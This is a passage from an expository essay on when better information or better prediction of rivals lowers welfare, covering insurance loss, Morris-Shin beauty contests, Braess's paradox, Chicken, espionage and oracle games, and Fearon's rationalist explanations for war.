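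The two-person example satisfies this condition, because both people have the same square-root utility, and it shows why the condition produces a loss. Each person's claim is worth 50 before the news. Afterward it is worth more or less than 50, but still 50 on average, so the news replaces a sure 50 with a gamble, which both people dislike. A hypothetical owner of both claims would have 100 either way and would not care about the news. Schlee makes the general point that the representative agent is indifferent to information that every real person dislikes. An economist who judged the announcement by its effect on the representative agent would therefore miss the loss.

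The most important exception to this result is an economy with production. In a second version of the corn example, each person can give up one unit now for 2.5 units next year, but has to choose in advance whether the extra corn will arrive in a good year or a bad one. Without news, everyone chooses the bad year, when corn is scarcer, but with public news everyone chooses the year that will actually happen. Public news therefore has social value here, raising expected utility by about 0.007 on Hirshleifer's figures. The private incentive to get the news is still far out of proportion to that value, because someone who alone learned it would gain about 0.67, some 90 times as much.

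When public information also prevents people from insuring themselves, the gain from better decisions has to be large to make up for the loss. In the two-person example, suppose early news let the winner turn the 100 into a larger prize. Both people would prefer the early news to a certain 50 only if that prize exceeded 200.

The second exception is *incomplete markets*, in which people cannot buy insurance against each risk separately. Suppose a farmer earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought or a flood. Normal years have probability 1/2, and droughts and floods 1/4 each. The only contract available is fairly priced and pays more the more it rains. The farmer can't use it, because any position that pays out in a drought loses money in a flood. If utility is the square root of income, the farmer's expected utility is 5. A public forecast that rules out either drought or flood would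 help. If it rules out flood, the farmer can bet against rain and guarantee an income of 50, which has a utility of 7.07. But a forecast that gave the exact weather before anyone could trade would return expected utility to 5, because nobody sells insurance against a drought that is certain.

| Public news before trading | Farmer's expected utility |
|---|---|
| None | 5.00 |
| Either drought or flood ruled out | 7.07 |
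| Exact weather | 5.00 |

In *Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information*, Eckwert and Zilcha (2003) describe two forces that determine the value of information. Information raises welfare by improving individual decisions, which they call the Blackwell effect, and lowers it by removing opportunities to share risk. Which force is stronger depends on the contracts available. According to *Value of Information with Sequential Futures Markets* (1981), better information can help or hurt when people can trade only futures contracts for fixed delivery, but it almost surely helps when they can also trade options.

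*Limited enforcement* matters because the winner has to hand over 50 after learning that they have won. If neither a court nor the prospect of future dealings can make the winner pay, the agreement insures nobody, and expected utility is 5 whether or not the news comes early. If a court can enforce payments of up to 20, the winner keeps 80 and the loser gets 20, for an expected utility of 6.71. Early news then lowers each person's expected utility by 1.71, compared with 2.07 when the full payment can be enforced, so people lose more from early news when they can make more reliable promises.

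### Rivals who don't yet know who is stronger

The same reasoning applies to a dispute. Two rivals want a prize of 100, and each is equally likely to be the stronger. If they fight, the stronger one wins, but the fight destroys 10 of the prize. While neither knows who is stronger, both would sign a binding agreement to split the prize equally, which gives each a utility of 7.07.

Suppose an announcement names the stronger rival before they sign. That rival will now refuse 50, because fighting would bring in 90. The weaker rival would get nothing from a fight. Both would therefore rather accept a peaceful division that gives the stronger rival between 90 and 100 than fight. If they settle on 95 and 5, expected utility before the announcement is about 5.99, compared with about 4.74 if they fought.

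The early news lowers each rival's expected utility by about 1.08 without causing a fight. It rules out a pact that would have insured both of them against being the weaker one, but they can still bargain. They also now agree about who would win, which removes one common obstacle to a settlement, uncertainty about relative strength. The news would lead to a fight only if something else stopped them from dividing the prize.

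The pact also has to be binding. If the stronger rival could abandon it as soon as the difference in strength became obvious, the pact would never have insured anyone, and early news would have no insurance to destroy.

### Leaning too hard on a shared signal

Public information can also do harm where there is no insurance to lose. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models a large group of people who each want to choose a number close to both an unknown quantity and the numbers others choose. The model draws on Keynes's comparison of financial markets to a beauty contest in which the judges win by guessing what the other judges will choose.

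Let $\theta$ be the unknown quantity and $a_i$ the number that person $i$ chooses. Each person's payoff is

$$u_i = -(1-r)(a_i-\theta)^2 - r(L_i - \bar{L}),$$

where $L_i$ is the average squared distance between $a_i$ and everyone's choices, $\bar{L}$ is the average of $L_i$ over the whole group, and $r$, which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight on matching others. The matching part is zero-sum. Those who are better than average at matching gain exactly what the others lose, so it cancels out across the group. Welfare therefore depends only on how close people get to $\theta$. Morris and Shin measure it as minus the average of $(a_i-\theta)^2$.

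Everyone sees a public signal $y$, and each person also sees a private signal $x_i$. Both equal $\theta$ plus independent noise. The *precision* of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its noise. Write $\alpha$ for the precision of the public signal and $\beta$ for that of each private signal. The best estimate of $\theta$ gives $y$ a weight of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. In the only equilibrium, however, each person chooses

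$$a_i = \frac{\alpha y + (1-r)\beta x_i}{\alpha + (1-r)\beta}.$$

The factor $1-r$ reduces the weight on the private signal because $y$ predicts other people better than $x_i$ does. Suppose the two signals are equally precise. Person $i$'s best estimate of $\theta$ is then half $y$ and half $x_i$. But their best guess of the average person's estimate is three quarters $y$ and one quarter $x_i$, because everyone else has also seen $y$ and nobody else has seen $x_i$. Their best guess of what others guess the average estimate to be is seven eighths $y$, and so on. The more people care about matching each other, the more these later guesses matter, and the more everyone relies on $y$.

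If $y$ is wrong, everyone is then wrong in the same direction. Expected welfare is

$$W = -\frac{\alpha + (1-r)^2\beta}{[\alpha + (1-r)\beta]^2}.$$

For $r = 3/4$ and $\beta = 1$, the last two columns of the table compare equilibrium welfare with what the group could achieve if everyone chose their best estimate of $\theta$.

| Public precision | Equilibrium weight on public signal | Weight in best estimate | Welfare in equilibrium | Welfare with best estimates |
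|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/9 | −1.33 | −0.89 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | −1.00 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 4/5 | 1/2 | −0.68 | −0.50 |

A poor public signal makes the group worse off than no public signal. Only when its precision passes 1/2 does it start to do more good than harm. Making a public signal slightly more precise lowers welfare exactly when

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} < (2r-1)(1-r).$$

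This can happen only if $r$ is above 1/2, so that people care more about matching each other than about being right. If people have no private signals, a more precise public signal always helps. More precise private signals help in every case.

### How bad the signal has to be

Many readers took this as an argument for central banks to say less, but Svensson (2006), in a comment also called *Social Value of Public Information*, used the same model to argue the opposite. The right-hand side of the condition above is at most 1/8, which it reaches at $r = 3/4$. So making the public signal more precise can do harm only if its noise variance is more than eight times that of each person's private signal. At $r = 5/8$ or $7/8$, the noise variance must be more than 10⅔ times as large. Central banks spend far more on data than any private forecaster does, and Svensson cites evidence that the Federal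 Reserve's forecasts were more accurate than private ones.

He also compared having a public signal with having none, and found that the signal helps whenever $\alpha$ exceeds $(2r-1)\beta$. Because this threshold is always less than $\beta$, a public signal at least as precise as the private ones always helps.

Morris, Shin and Tong, in a reply also called *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted these conclusions but noted that the threshold can be high when matching matters a lot. At $r = 0.95$, a public signal needs 90% of the precision of a private one to be better than nothing. They also showed that Svensson's comparison depends on the signals having independent errors. In their example, two people's private signals share part of their error, as they might if both people believed the same mistaken conventional wisdom. The central bank has two sources of its own, one of which contains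 some of that shared error. It can publish its best estimate from both sources or an estimate from the uncontaminated source alone.

If the contamination is as strong as the bank's independent noise, the best estimate has half the noise variance of the clean source alone and is as precise as each private signal. Welfare is still lower with the best estimate, at −0.39 compared with −0.35, because its error is partly the same as everyone else's. Svensson thought half as much contamination was a more sensible assumption, and in that case publishing the best estimate raises welfare to −0.20. Who is right depends on how much of their error real forecasters share, which the formulas alone cannot determine.

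James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, let the bank take direct policy actions as well as make announcements, and found that this considerably strengthened Morris and Shin's original conclusion.

### What people do with the two signals

Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information*, tested the game on 288 people, mostly students, in 18 sessions in Strasbourg. In each period, the computer paired participants at random and drew a number between 50 and 450. Each participant saw a private signal within 10 of the number, and each pair shared a public signal, also within 10. In the version with $r = 1/2$, a player earned 200 points minus the sum of two squared distances, from the player's choice to the number and from the player's choice to the partner's.

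The two signals were equally accurate, so someone who cared only about the number should weight them equally. In equilibrium, the weight on the public signal is $1/(2-r)$. Cornand and Heinemann also considered shallower reasoning. A *level-1* player weights the signals equally, and a *level-2* player best responds to a level-1 partner by giving the public signal a weight of $1/2 + r/4$.

| Weight on matching the partner | Level-1 weight on public signal | Level-2 weight | Equilibrium weight |
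|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.563 | 0.571 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |

(When only matching counts, any rule that both players follow to the same choice is an equilibrium. The table gives the limit of the equilibria as $r$ approaches 1.)

On average, participants gave the public signal more weight than the private one, and they gave it more when matching mattered more. But the weight was smaller than the equilibrium prediction and closer to the level-2 prediction. Even when only matching counted, participants still used their private signals, which prevented them from coordinating fully. At $r = 1/4$, the equilibrium and level-2 predictions are too close to distinguish meaningfully, so the evidence for shallow reasoning comes mainly from the other two versions. Participants' stated beliefs suggest another cause, because they underestimated how much the public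 signal revealed about what their partner believed. *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition* (Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand, 2019) reports a later experiment that also found weaker reactions than theory predicts, partly because participants paid too little attention to public disclosures.

Shallow reasoning protects the group from the harm that public information can do. Cornand and Heinemann show that with level-2 players, a more precise public signal always raises welfare in Morris and Shin's model. We can see why by taking the worst row of the earlier table, where $r = 3/4$, $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 1/8$, and raising everyone's level of reasoning one step at a time.

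| How people choose | Weight on public signal | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate of $\theta$ (level 1) | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Best response to level 1 (level 2) | 0.19 | −0.94 |
| Best response to level 2 (level 3) | 0.23 | −1.03 |
| Equilibrium | 0.33 | −1.33 |

With no public signal, welfare is −1, so the signal helps level-2 players and hurts level-3 players. In equilibrium, where everyone correctly predicts how the others use their signals, the group does worst of all. Players who model each other better end up worse off here, although they have nothing to fight over, because each extra step of prediction leads them to put more weight on the same noisy signal.

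### A general test

The loss in Morris and Shin's model depends on the assumption that matching has no value to the group. Where matching is useful, public information looks much better. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) gives a criterion that covers both kinds of setting, for a broad class of games with many players and quadratic payoffs.

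They compare two numbers. The *equilibrium degree of coordination*, here $c$, is how far a person's best action moves when they expect the average action to rise by one unit. The *socially optimal degree of coordination*, $c^*$, is the value of $c$ that would lead people to use their information in the way that is best for the group. It is given by

$$c^* = 1 - \frac{V}{D},$$

where $V$ measures the cost to the group when everyone misses the target together and $D$ the cost when people's actions scatter. If scatter is more costly than a shared mistake, the group benefits when people rely more on what they all know. In Morris and Shin's model the two costs are equal, so $c^* = 0$, while $c = r$. People coordinate too much whenever $r$ is above zero.

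If $c = c^*$ and the group would also reach the best outcome with full information, then more precise information of either kind raises welfare. The players behave as a single planner would want, so better information helps them for the same reason it helps a lone decision-maker.

If the outcome would be best with full information, public information can do harm when $c$ is above $c^*$, and private information can do harm when $c$ is below it. For example, investors whose projects make each other more productive coordinate too little, so public news always raises welfare, even though it makes their total investment more volatile.

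In the third case, the outcome would be bad even if everyone knew everything. Either kind of information can then do harm by bringing people closer to that outcome. Sharing information always raises profits among many small firms that compete by setting prices, but it may not among firms that compete by choosing quantities.

### Drivers who learn of a shortcut

Opening a new road can lengthen everyone's journey, even when all drivers are fully informed. This is called *Braess's paradox*. Daron Acemoglu and co-authors study an informational version, in which the road already exists and the drivers who learn about it end up with longer journeys than before.

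Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city centre. The northern route starts with a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it, followed by a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. Half the drivers take each route, so each journey takes $20 + 45 = 65$ minutes.

A shortcut joins the midpoints of the two routes and takes no time. A driver who knows about it can use both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones. If $m$ drivers know about the shortcut, they all use it, and the others still split equally between the two routes. Each narrow road then carries $2{,}000 + m/2$ drivers. The trip takes $40 + m/100$ minutes for an informed driver and $65 + m/200$ minutes for an uninformed one.

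| Drivers who know about the shortcut | Their journey | Other drivers' journey | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 min | 65 min |
| 1,000 | 50 min | 70 min | 65 min |
| 3,000 | 70 min | 80 min | 72.5 min |
| 4,000 | 80 min | – | 80 min |

When 1,000 drivers know, they save 15 minutes each but make the other 3,000 lose 5 minutes each. When 3,000 know, even the informed drivers take 5 minutes longer than when nobody knew. Informed drivers break even when 2,500 know.

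A driver who alone learned of the shortcut would get to the centre in 40 minutes, so the information is valuable to each driver individually, as in Neyman's theorem. The harm comes from a navigation app telling thousands of drivers at once. No driver can escape it by ignoring the app, because when 3,000 drivers know about the shortcut, one who went back to the old route would need 80 minutes instead of 70.

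## When predicting the opponent's move is a disadvantage

The drivers who learned of the shortcut learned a fact about the world. A player can also learn what another player is going to do, which reduces what Awaya and Krishna call strategic uncertainty. Forecasting a storm doesn't change when it arrives, but a rival who expects someone to foresee their move may choose a different one. A player who can perfectly foresee a rival's move therefore becomes a follower, and in many games followers do badly.

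### Seeing a rival's output

Two firms sell the same product. They have no costs, and the price is 1 minus their total output. If firm 1 makes $q_1$, firm 2 earns $q_2(1 - q_1 - q_2)$, which is highest at

$$q_2 = \frac{1-q_1}{2}.$$

When neither firm can see the other's choice, each makes 1/3. If firm 2 instead sees firm 1's output before choosing its own, and firm 1 knows this, firm 1 can count on firm 2 to cut back by half a unit for every extra unit firm 1 makes. Firm 1's profit becomes $q_1(1-q_1)/2$, which is highest at $q_1 = 1/2$, so firm 1 makes 1/2 and firm 2 makes only 1/4.

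| | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the other's output | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Firm 2 sees firm 1's output | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

Bertschinger and colleagues point out that firm 2 cannot credibly ignore what it has seen. Once firm 1 has made 1/2, firm 2 would earn only 1/18 by sticking to 1/3. The firms' combined profit also falls, from 2/9 to 3/16, though their customers pay less.

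The follower can also gain from seeing the leader's move. Suppose the firms sell slightly different products and choose prices, and each sells 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. If they choose at the same time, both charge 2/3 and earn about 0.444. If firm 2 sees firm 1's price first, firm 1 charges more (5/7) because it expects firm 2 to raise its price in response. Firm 1 then earns 0.446 and firm 2 earns 0.460. *First Mover and Second Mover Advantages* (Gal-Or, 1985) argues that whether the follower gains or loses depends on how it responds. The leader has reason to be aggressive if it expects the follower to back down, and mild if it expects the follower to match it.

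### Chicken and the paradox of omniscience

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Each wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash. Driver 1's payoff comes first.

| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Driver 1 keeps going | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the equilibrium that treats the drivers alike, each swerves half the time, they crash a quarter of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 2.5. Suppose driver 1 can foresee driver 2's choice perfectly, and driver 2 knows it. Driver 2 keeps going, because driver 1 will foresee this and swerve. Driver 1 gets 2 and driver 2 gets 4.

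Brams (1983) calls this the *paradox of omniscience* in *Superior Beings*, a book that uses game theory to study how people might recognise and deal with a being of godlike powers. An all-knowing player loses at Chicken to an ordinary player only if the ordinary player knows about its powers. If driver 2 didn't know and still swerved half the time, driver 1 would keep going whenever driver 2 was about to swerve, and would average 3. With these payoffs, foresight is worth +0.5 to driver 1 when it is secret and −0.5 when driver 2 knows about it.

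The driver who can predict the other's move does worse, but the drivers no longer crash. Their total payoff rises from 5 to 6, and driver 2's payoff rises by more than the total does. So the paradox does not yet show that prediction causes fights. It does, however, give each driver a reason to commit to a move first and let the other predict it, and if both try this, they may still crash. This is the problem of *commitment races*, which comes up again in the argument about AI systems.

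### Choosing not to know

If foresight can hurt, a player may do better by openly giving it up. Schelling stressed this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one example, two people parachute into unfamiliar country and have to find each other. Each knows only their own position, and normally they would agree by radio to meet somewhere in between. But if one of them has a radio that can transmit but not receive, that person can announce their position and wait there. The other cannot negotiate and has to walk the whole way, so a parachutist who understood this might break their own receiver on purpose.

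Schelling made the same point about threats. A threat works only if the victim receives it, so someone who expects one may do better by becoming unreachable before it arrives. As in the reliance game, the parachutist and the intended victim gain only if the other side knows that they can't receive messages.

*Do People Make Strategic Commitments?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2010) tested whether people choose not to see an opponent's move. Two players bargain over a sum of money, with the first stating a demand and then the second. If the demands fit within the sum, each player gets what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. A second player who sees a very large first demand can only take what is left or leave both with nothing, so the first player has a reason to demand nearly everything. In the experiment, the second player could commit beforehand to not seeing the first demand. The first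 player then can't use a large demand to pressure the second, and an equal split becomes a natural goal.

Participants did learn to refuse the information, but only after a lot of experience. This slow learning matters for predicting how real bargainers behave, because many of them face a given situation only once. Poulsen and Roos also found only weak evidence that the order of moves mattered by itself, when one player made a demand first but the other could not see it.

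### A little doubt about what the leader did

So far the follower has seen the leader's move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that the whole first-mover advantage disappears if the observation is even slightly noisy. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this claim in an experiment with the payoffs below, which resemble those of two firms choosing outputs. Payoffs are in Deutschmarks, with the first mover's listed first (the names of the actions are mine).

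| | Second mover yields | Second mover holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| First mover is bold | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| First mover is modest | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the second mover can't see the first move, the first mover does better by being modest whatever the second mover does, so the second mover holds firm and earns 4.80. If the second mover can see it, the first mover is bold, and the second mover yields and earns 2.40.

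If the second mover's signal is wrong 1% of the time, there is no longer an equilibrium in which the first mover is certain to be bold. A second mover who was sure of the first mover's boldness would treat any "modest" signal as an error, and so would always yield. But then the first mover would do better to be modest and collect 6.40. The only equilibrium in *pure strategies*, in which nobody randomises, is the one where the first mover is modest and the second mover ignores the signal.

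Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell had no good reason to leave out equilibria in which players randomise. When the noise is small, one of these always lies close to the noise-free outcome. With 10% noise in the game above, the first mover is bold 90% of the time. The second mover always yields after a "bold" signal and yields 37.5% of the time after a "modest" one. On average, the first mover earns 4.60 and the second mover earns 2.48. Seeing the first move, even through a fairly poor signal, still reduces the second mover's payoff by almost half from the 4.80.

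Huck and Müller had 120 economics students in Berlin play five rounds, each with a new partner. Each version of the game had 20 first movers, and the table shows how many of them were bold.

| Round | No noise | 1% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 |

The first round at 10% noise looks a bit like what Bagwell predicted. After that, play moves away from his prediction in both noisy versions, and by the end the 1% group is almost uniformly bold. Huck and Müller attribute the decline in the version without noise largely to boredom. The groups are small, and 14 out of 20 is well below the predicted 90%, but the first-mover advantage clearly did not disappear.

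Várdy gets a related result by replacing the noise with a fee. If the second mover has to pay anything to see the first move, the first-mover advantage again disappears in every pure-strategy equilibrium, because nobody pays to see a move they are certain of. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, object that this certainty is unrealistic because second movers usually have some doubt about the first mover's aims or good sense. That doubt gives them a reason to look, which gives the first mover a reason to commit.

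They put a version of the two-firm game inside a compound game like Neyman's, so that the first mover knows only the probability that the second mover can see its move. If the second mover is known to be unable to see the move, each firm earns 6. If it is known to be able to see it, the first mover earns 7 and the second mover earns 2. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer derive the top and bottom rows of this table, and the middle row follows from the same payoffs.

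| Chance that the second mover sees | First mover gets | Second mover who can't see gets | Second mover who sees gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 70% | 6.40 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| Above 3/4 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

In the top and bottom rows, the second mover gains nothing from seeing the move, because it has already worked out what the move will be. The drop from 6 to 2 happens because the first mover believes it is probably being watched. A second mover that couldn't see the move would lose just as much if the first mover believed it probably could.

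### Spying that the other side cannot see

In practice, a player who can predict others has usually paid for the ability and not announced it. *Games with espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 2004) studies games in which one player can buy noisy information about the other's plans before play starts. When each player has two actions, Solan and Yariv find that the price determines whether the spy buys information but not how much, and that the spy acts on the information as though it were certain. In market-entry games, spying occurs only if the player being spied on could gain by committing to a plan first.

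A simplified example shows why these things occur together. An entrant can stay out and get 0, or enter and get 1 if the incumbent shares the market and −1 if the incumbent fights. The incumbent gets 2 if nobody enters, 1 if it shares and −1 if it fights. The incumbent settles its plan in advance, and the entrant can pay a fixed price $c < 1/2$ to see exactly what the plan is.

Without spying, the entrant would come in and the incumbent would share the market. With spying, there is an equilibrium in which a fraction $c$ of incumbents plan to fight and two thirds of entrants spy before deciding whether to enter. An incumbent who plans to fight gets 2 from every entrant who spies and −1 from every entrant who doesn't, for an average of 1, the same as from sharing. The two-thirds figure does not depend on $c$. An entrant expects $1 - 2c$ whether it spies or not, compared with 1 if spying were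 impossible.

Some incumbents plan to fight here only because entrants might look, and a fraction $c/3$ of encounters end in a fight that would not otherwise have happened. The ability to read a rival's plans therefore produces fighting in this case, but the example is weak because the fights become rarer as the cost of spying falls, and there is another equilibrium in which nobody looks and nobody fights. In an earlier version of their paper, Solan and Yariv (1998) describe the same split among incumbents when spying costs are small.

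Who benefits from spying can depend on whether the rival knows how accurate it is. *Strategically Acting on Information* (Wang, 2024) summarises a model by Barrachina, Tauman and Urbano in which an entrant spies on an incumbent's investment in capacity. When both firms know how accurate the spying is, the incumbent benefits from it, and benefits more as accuracy rises. When only the entrant knows, greater accuracy benefits the entrant. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024), the second mover in a contest chooses how precise a signal of the leader's action to pay for. The leader keeps the full value of moving first and earns more than if the follower could observe the action perfectly for free.

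### Buying from an oracle

Young and Belmonte (2020), in *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information*, study a different way of buying a prediction. Player A pays an oracle $x$, and the oracle reveals player B's move with probability $I(x)$ and otherwise reveals nothing. Player B never learns how much A paid.

In one of their games, A tries to match B's choice between two actions. A match gives A 4 and B −1, and a mismatch gives A 0 and B 2. B can also decline to play, and then both get 0. Without the oracle, both choose at random, so A averages 2 and B averages 1/2. If A could see B's move for free every time, B would always decline and both would get 0.

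In between, B's average payoff from playing is $1/2 - 3I/2$, which falls to zero when A has a one-in-three chance of learning the move. Suppose $I(x) = \sqrt{kx}$, so that a higher $k$ gives A a better chance of learning the move for the same $x$. Their formulas then give the following.

| $k$ | Chance of learning B's move | How often B plays | A's payoff after paying | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
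| No oracle | 0 | Always | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 1/6 | 1/6 | Always | 2.17 | 0.25 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | Always | 2.33 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 67% | 1.56 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 33% | 0.78 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 17% | 0.39 | 0 |

A little prediction helps A, but once $k$ passes 7/18, A would be better off without the oracle. In the lower rows, A buys the same one-in-three chance and pays less for it from one row to the next, but B agrees to play less often. If B played more often, A would buy a better prediction, and B would lose by playing. As in the reliance game, secrecy doesn't help, because B can work out what A would buy.

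This pattern probably matters more for AI systems than the all-or-nothing cases do, because the price of simulating another system is likely to keep falling. In this game, the cheap oracle leads to lost business but no conflict, much as in the entry game in the first section.

A player who meets the same opponent repeatedly can protect the relationship by pretending to predict badly. In Wang's model, player 1 always knows what player 2 will do, while player 2 thinks player 1 is only guessing, with some unknown rate of success. Player 2 updates an estimate of that rate after each round and leaves for good once it exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is $1/(m+1)$, a patient player 1 deliberately fails $m$ times for each success and keeps the game going indefinitely. This is best if

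$$\delta^m + \delta^{m+1} > 1,$$

where $\delta$ is the weight player 1 puts on the next round relative to the current one. With a threshold of 1/2, $\delta$ has to exceed about 0.62, and with a threshold of 1/10 it has to exceed about 0.93. A perfect predictor facing someone that wary uses its ability in one round out of ten. Wang concedes that player 2 is rather mechanical here. A real opponent might notice a run of nine failures followed by a success.

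### Two scouts, and knowing what a rival wants

What if both sides can predict each other? Kuhle (2024), in *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, models two commanders who each prepare one of two plans. Player 1 wins if the plans match and player 2 wins if they differ. Each then gets a report on the other's preparations, which is right with probability $p$ for player 1 and $q$ for player 2. They fight only if both reports look favourable, and otherwise they start again with new plans. The chance of a battle in each round is

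$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p(1-q) + (1-p)q\big].$$

If both reports are pure guesswork, the chance of a battle in each round is 25%. It falls to 9% if both are right 90% of the time, and to zero if both are perfect, since one side always knows that it would lose. If the number of rounds is unlimited, a battle eventually happens whenever that chance is above zero. If player 1 can force a battle, the chance per round is 50% however good the reports are. So in this model, better mutual prediction reduces fighting only when either side can refuse to fight.

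Knowing what a rival wants is much safer than foreseeing its moves. To commit well, a leader has to know the follower's payoffs, because they determine how the follower will respond. Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024), in *Is Knowledge Power?*, study two players who repeat the same game many times. Each chooses a learning algorithm at the outset to play for them. The benchmark is a player's *Stackelberg value*, the payoff the player could get by committing to the best possible strategy and having the other respond to it.

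If one player knows all the payoffs and the other has only a partial signal of them, there is always an equilibrium in which the informed player gets its Stackelberg value. In some games, no equilibrium gives the partly informed player its Stackelberg value. This can happen even when that player learns the game, because if it used what it learned, the informed player would have switched to an algorithm that revealed less. When neither player fully knows the payoffs, the player with the worse signal may be the one that gets its Stackelberg value, if the structure of the game lets it learn the rest faster.

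Modelling accuracy therefore covers two abilities with different consequences. Knowing a rival's costs lets a firm commit to a better output. But if everyone expects the firm to see its rival's output before choosing its own, it ends up responding to the rival's commitment.

### Does skill at reading others spread?

The problem might disappear over time, as good predictors replace poor ones until everyone can predict everyone else. Evolutionary models, in which types of player that earn more become more common, give mixed support for this.

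*Evolution of Smart_n Players* (Stahl, 1993) models a hierarchy of player types in which the lowest type uses a fixed strategy and each higher type predicts what the lower types will do and responds to that. The lowest type need not die out. If its fixed strategy happens to be right, it earns as much as a player who works out the answer, and more if thinking reduces payoffs at all. *Evolution of Theories of Mind* (Mohlin, 2012) also found that less and more sophisticated types can coexist under plausible conditions.

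A fixed strategy is less likely to be right when the game keeps changing. In *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2016), players meet in games whose possible outcomes grow in number over time. A naive player has to learn what to do in each new game separately, while a sophisticated player learns what others prefer and applies this to games it has never seen. If two players choose in turn between two actions, the game has four possible endings. If each ending can be any of ten outcomes, there are 10,000 such games, but only 45 pairs of outcomes for which to learn the other player's preference. When new outcomes arrive at a suitable rate, only sophisticated players can keep up, and they take over. Their advantage comes from knowing what others want, which is safer than predicting their moves.

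Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, add the possibility of deceit. More sophisticated players pay a cost $k$ for their abilities and succeed in deceiving simpler ones with probability $q$. When the deception fails, both see each other's preferences. Suppose everyone is simple and plays an outcome that is best for the group, but a player could gain $g$ by cheating undetected. Roughly, the arrangement is stable if

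$$g < \frac{k}{q}$$

for every available level of sophistication. If cheating gains 1 and the deception works half the time, simple players are safe as long as sophistication costs more than 1/2.

These models are of little use for studying crashes, but the Chicken payoffs can help. In a large population where half the drivers always swerve and half always keep going, everyone averages 2.5 and a quarter of meetings end in a crash. Suppose a few drivers join who can foresee an opponent's choice, with nothing deducted from their payoffs for this ability. If others recognise them, everyone keeps going against them. The predictors then swerve and get 2, which is less than the average, so they die out.

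If others cannot recognise drivers with foresight, those drivers average 3 at first and spread. They eventually replace the drivers who always swerve, because they do at least as well against every opponent. But they never replace the drivers who always keep going, because they swerve whenever they meet one. If two drivers with foresight treat each other as ordinary players do, each swerving half the time, the population settles at 60% who always keep going and 40% with foresight. Everyone then averages 2.2, and 40% of meetings end in a crash. If two drivers with foresight can instead toss a coin to decide which of them swerves, the population settles at half of each type, and 25% of meetings end in a crash, the same rate as before anyone could predict.

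## Better information and the outbreak of conflict

The drivers in Chicken can't talk, share the road or pay each other to swerve, but most rivals can bargain in some such way before they fight. Both sides know that a fight will do them some damage, so there should be a settlement that leaves each better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops rational leaders from reaching one. His answers help separate the wars that better information could prevent from those it could not.

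### Why rivals fail to settle

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability $p$, and the fight costs them $c_A$ and $c_B$. A can then expect $p - c_A$ from fighting, and B can expect $1 - p - c_B$. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer peace whenever A's share $x$ satisfies

$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B.$$

This interval is the *bargaining range*, and its width equals the total cost of the fight. In Fearon's illustration, two parties can either divide \$100 or each pay \$20 to fight for an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is worth \$30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than \$30.

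The range disappears if both sides are too optimistic. If each is sure of winning, each expects \$80 from a fight, and no split of \$100 can satisfy them. But a rational leader who meets an equally confident rival should suspect that the rival knows something the leader doesn't. The two could compare what they know, agree on the odds and settle. Fearon therefore argues that ignorance alone does not explain war, and that we also need to know why the parties don't share their information.

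Fearon's explanation is that each side has reasons to bluff. A side that admits to being weak, or to dreading a fight, gets a worse deal. Fearon adds an opening announcement by B to a model in which only B knows its own willingness to fight. If B loses nothing by making it, B will say whatever gets it the best offer. A therefore learns nothing, and the risk of war is the same as if B had kept quiet (leaving aside equilibria in which A randomises its demand). In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

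An announcement is more believable when it is risky to make. A state that mobilises its army shows that it is willing to run a risk that a less determined state would avoid. The risk has to be real for this to work, so such signals can themselves lead to war.

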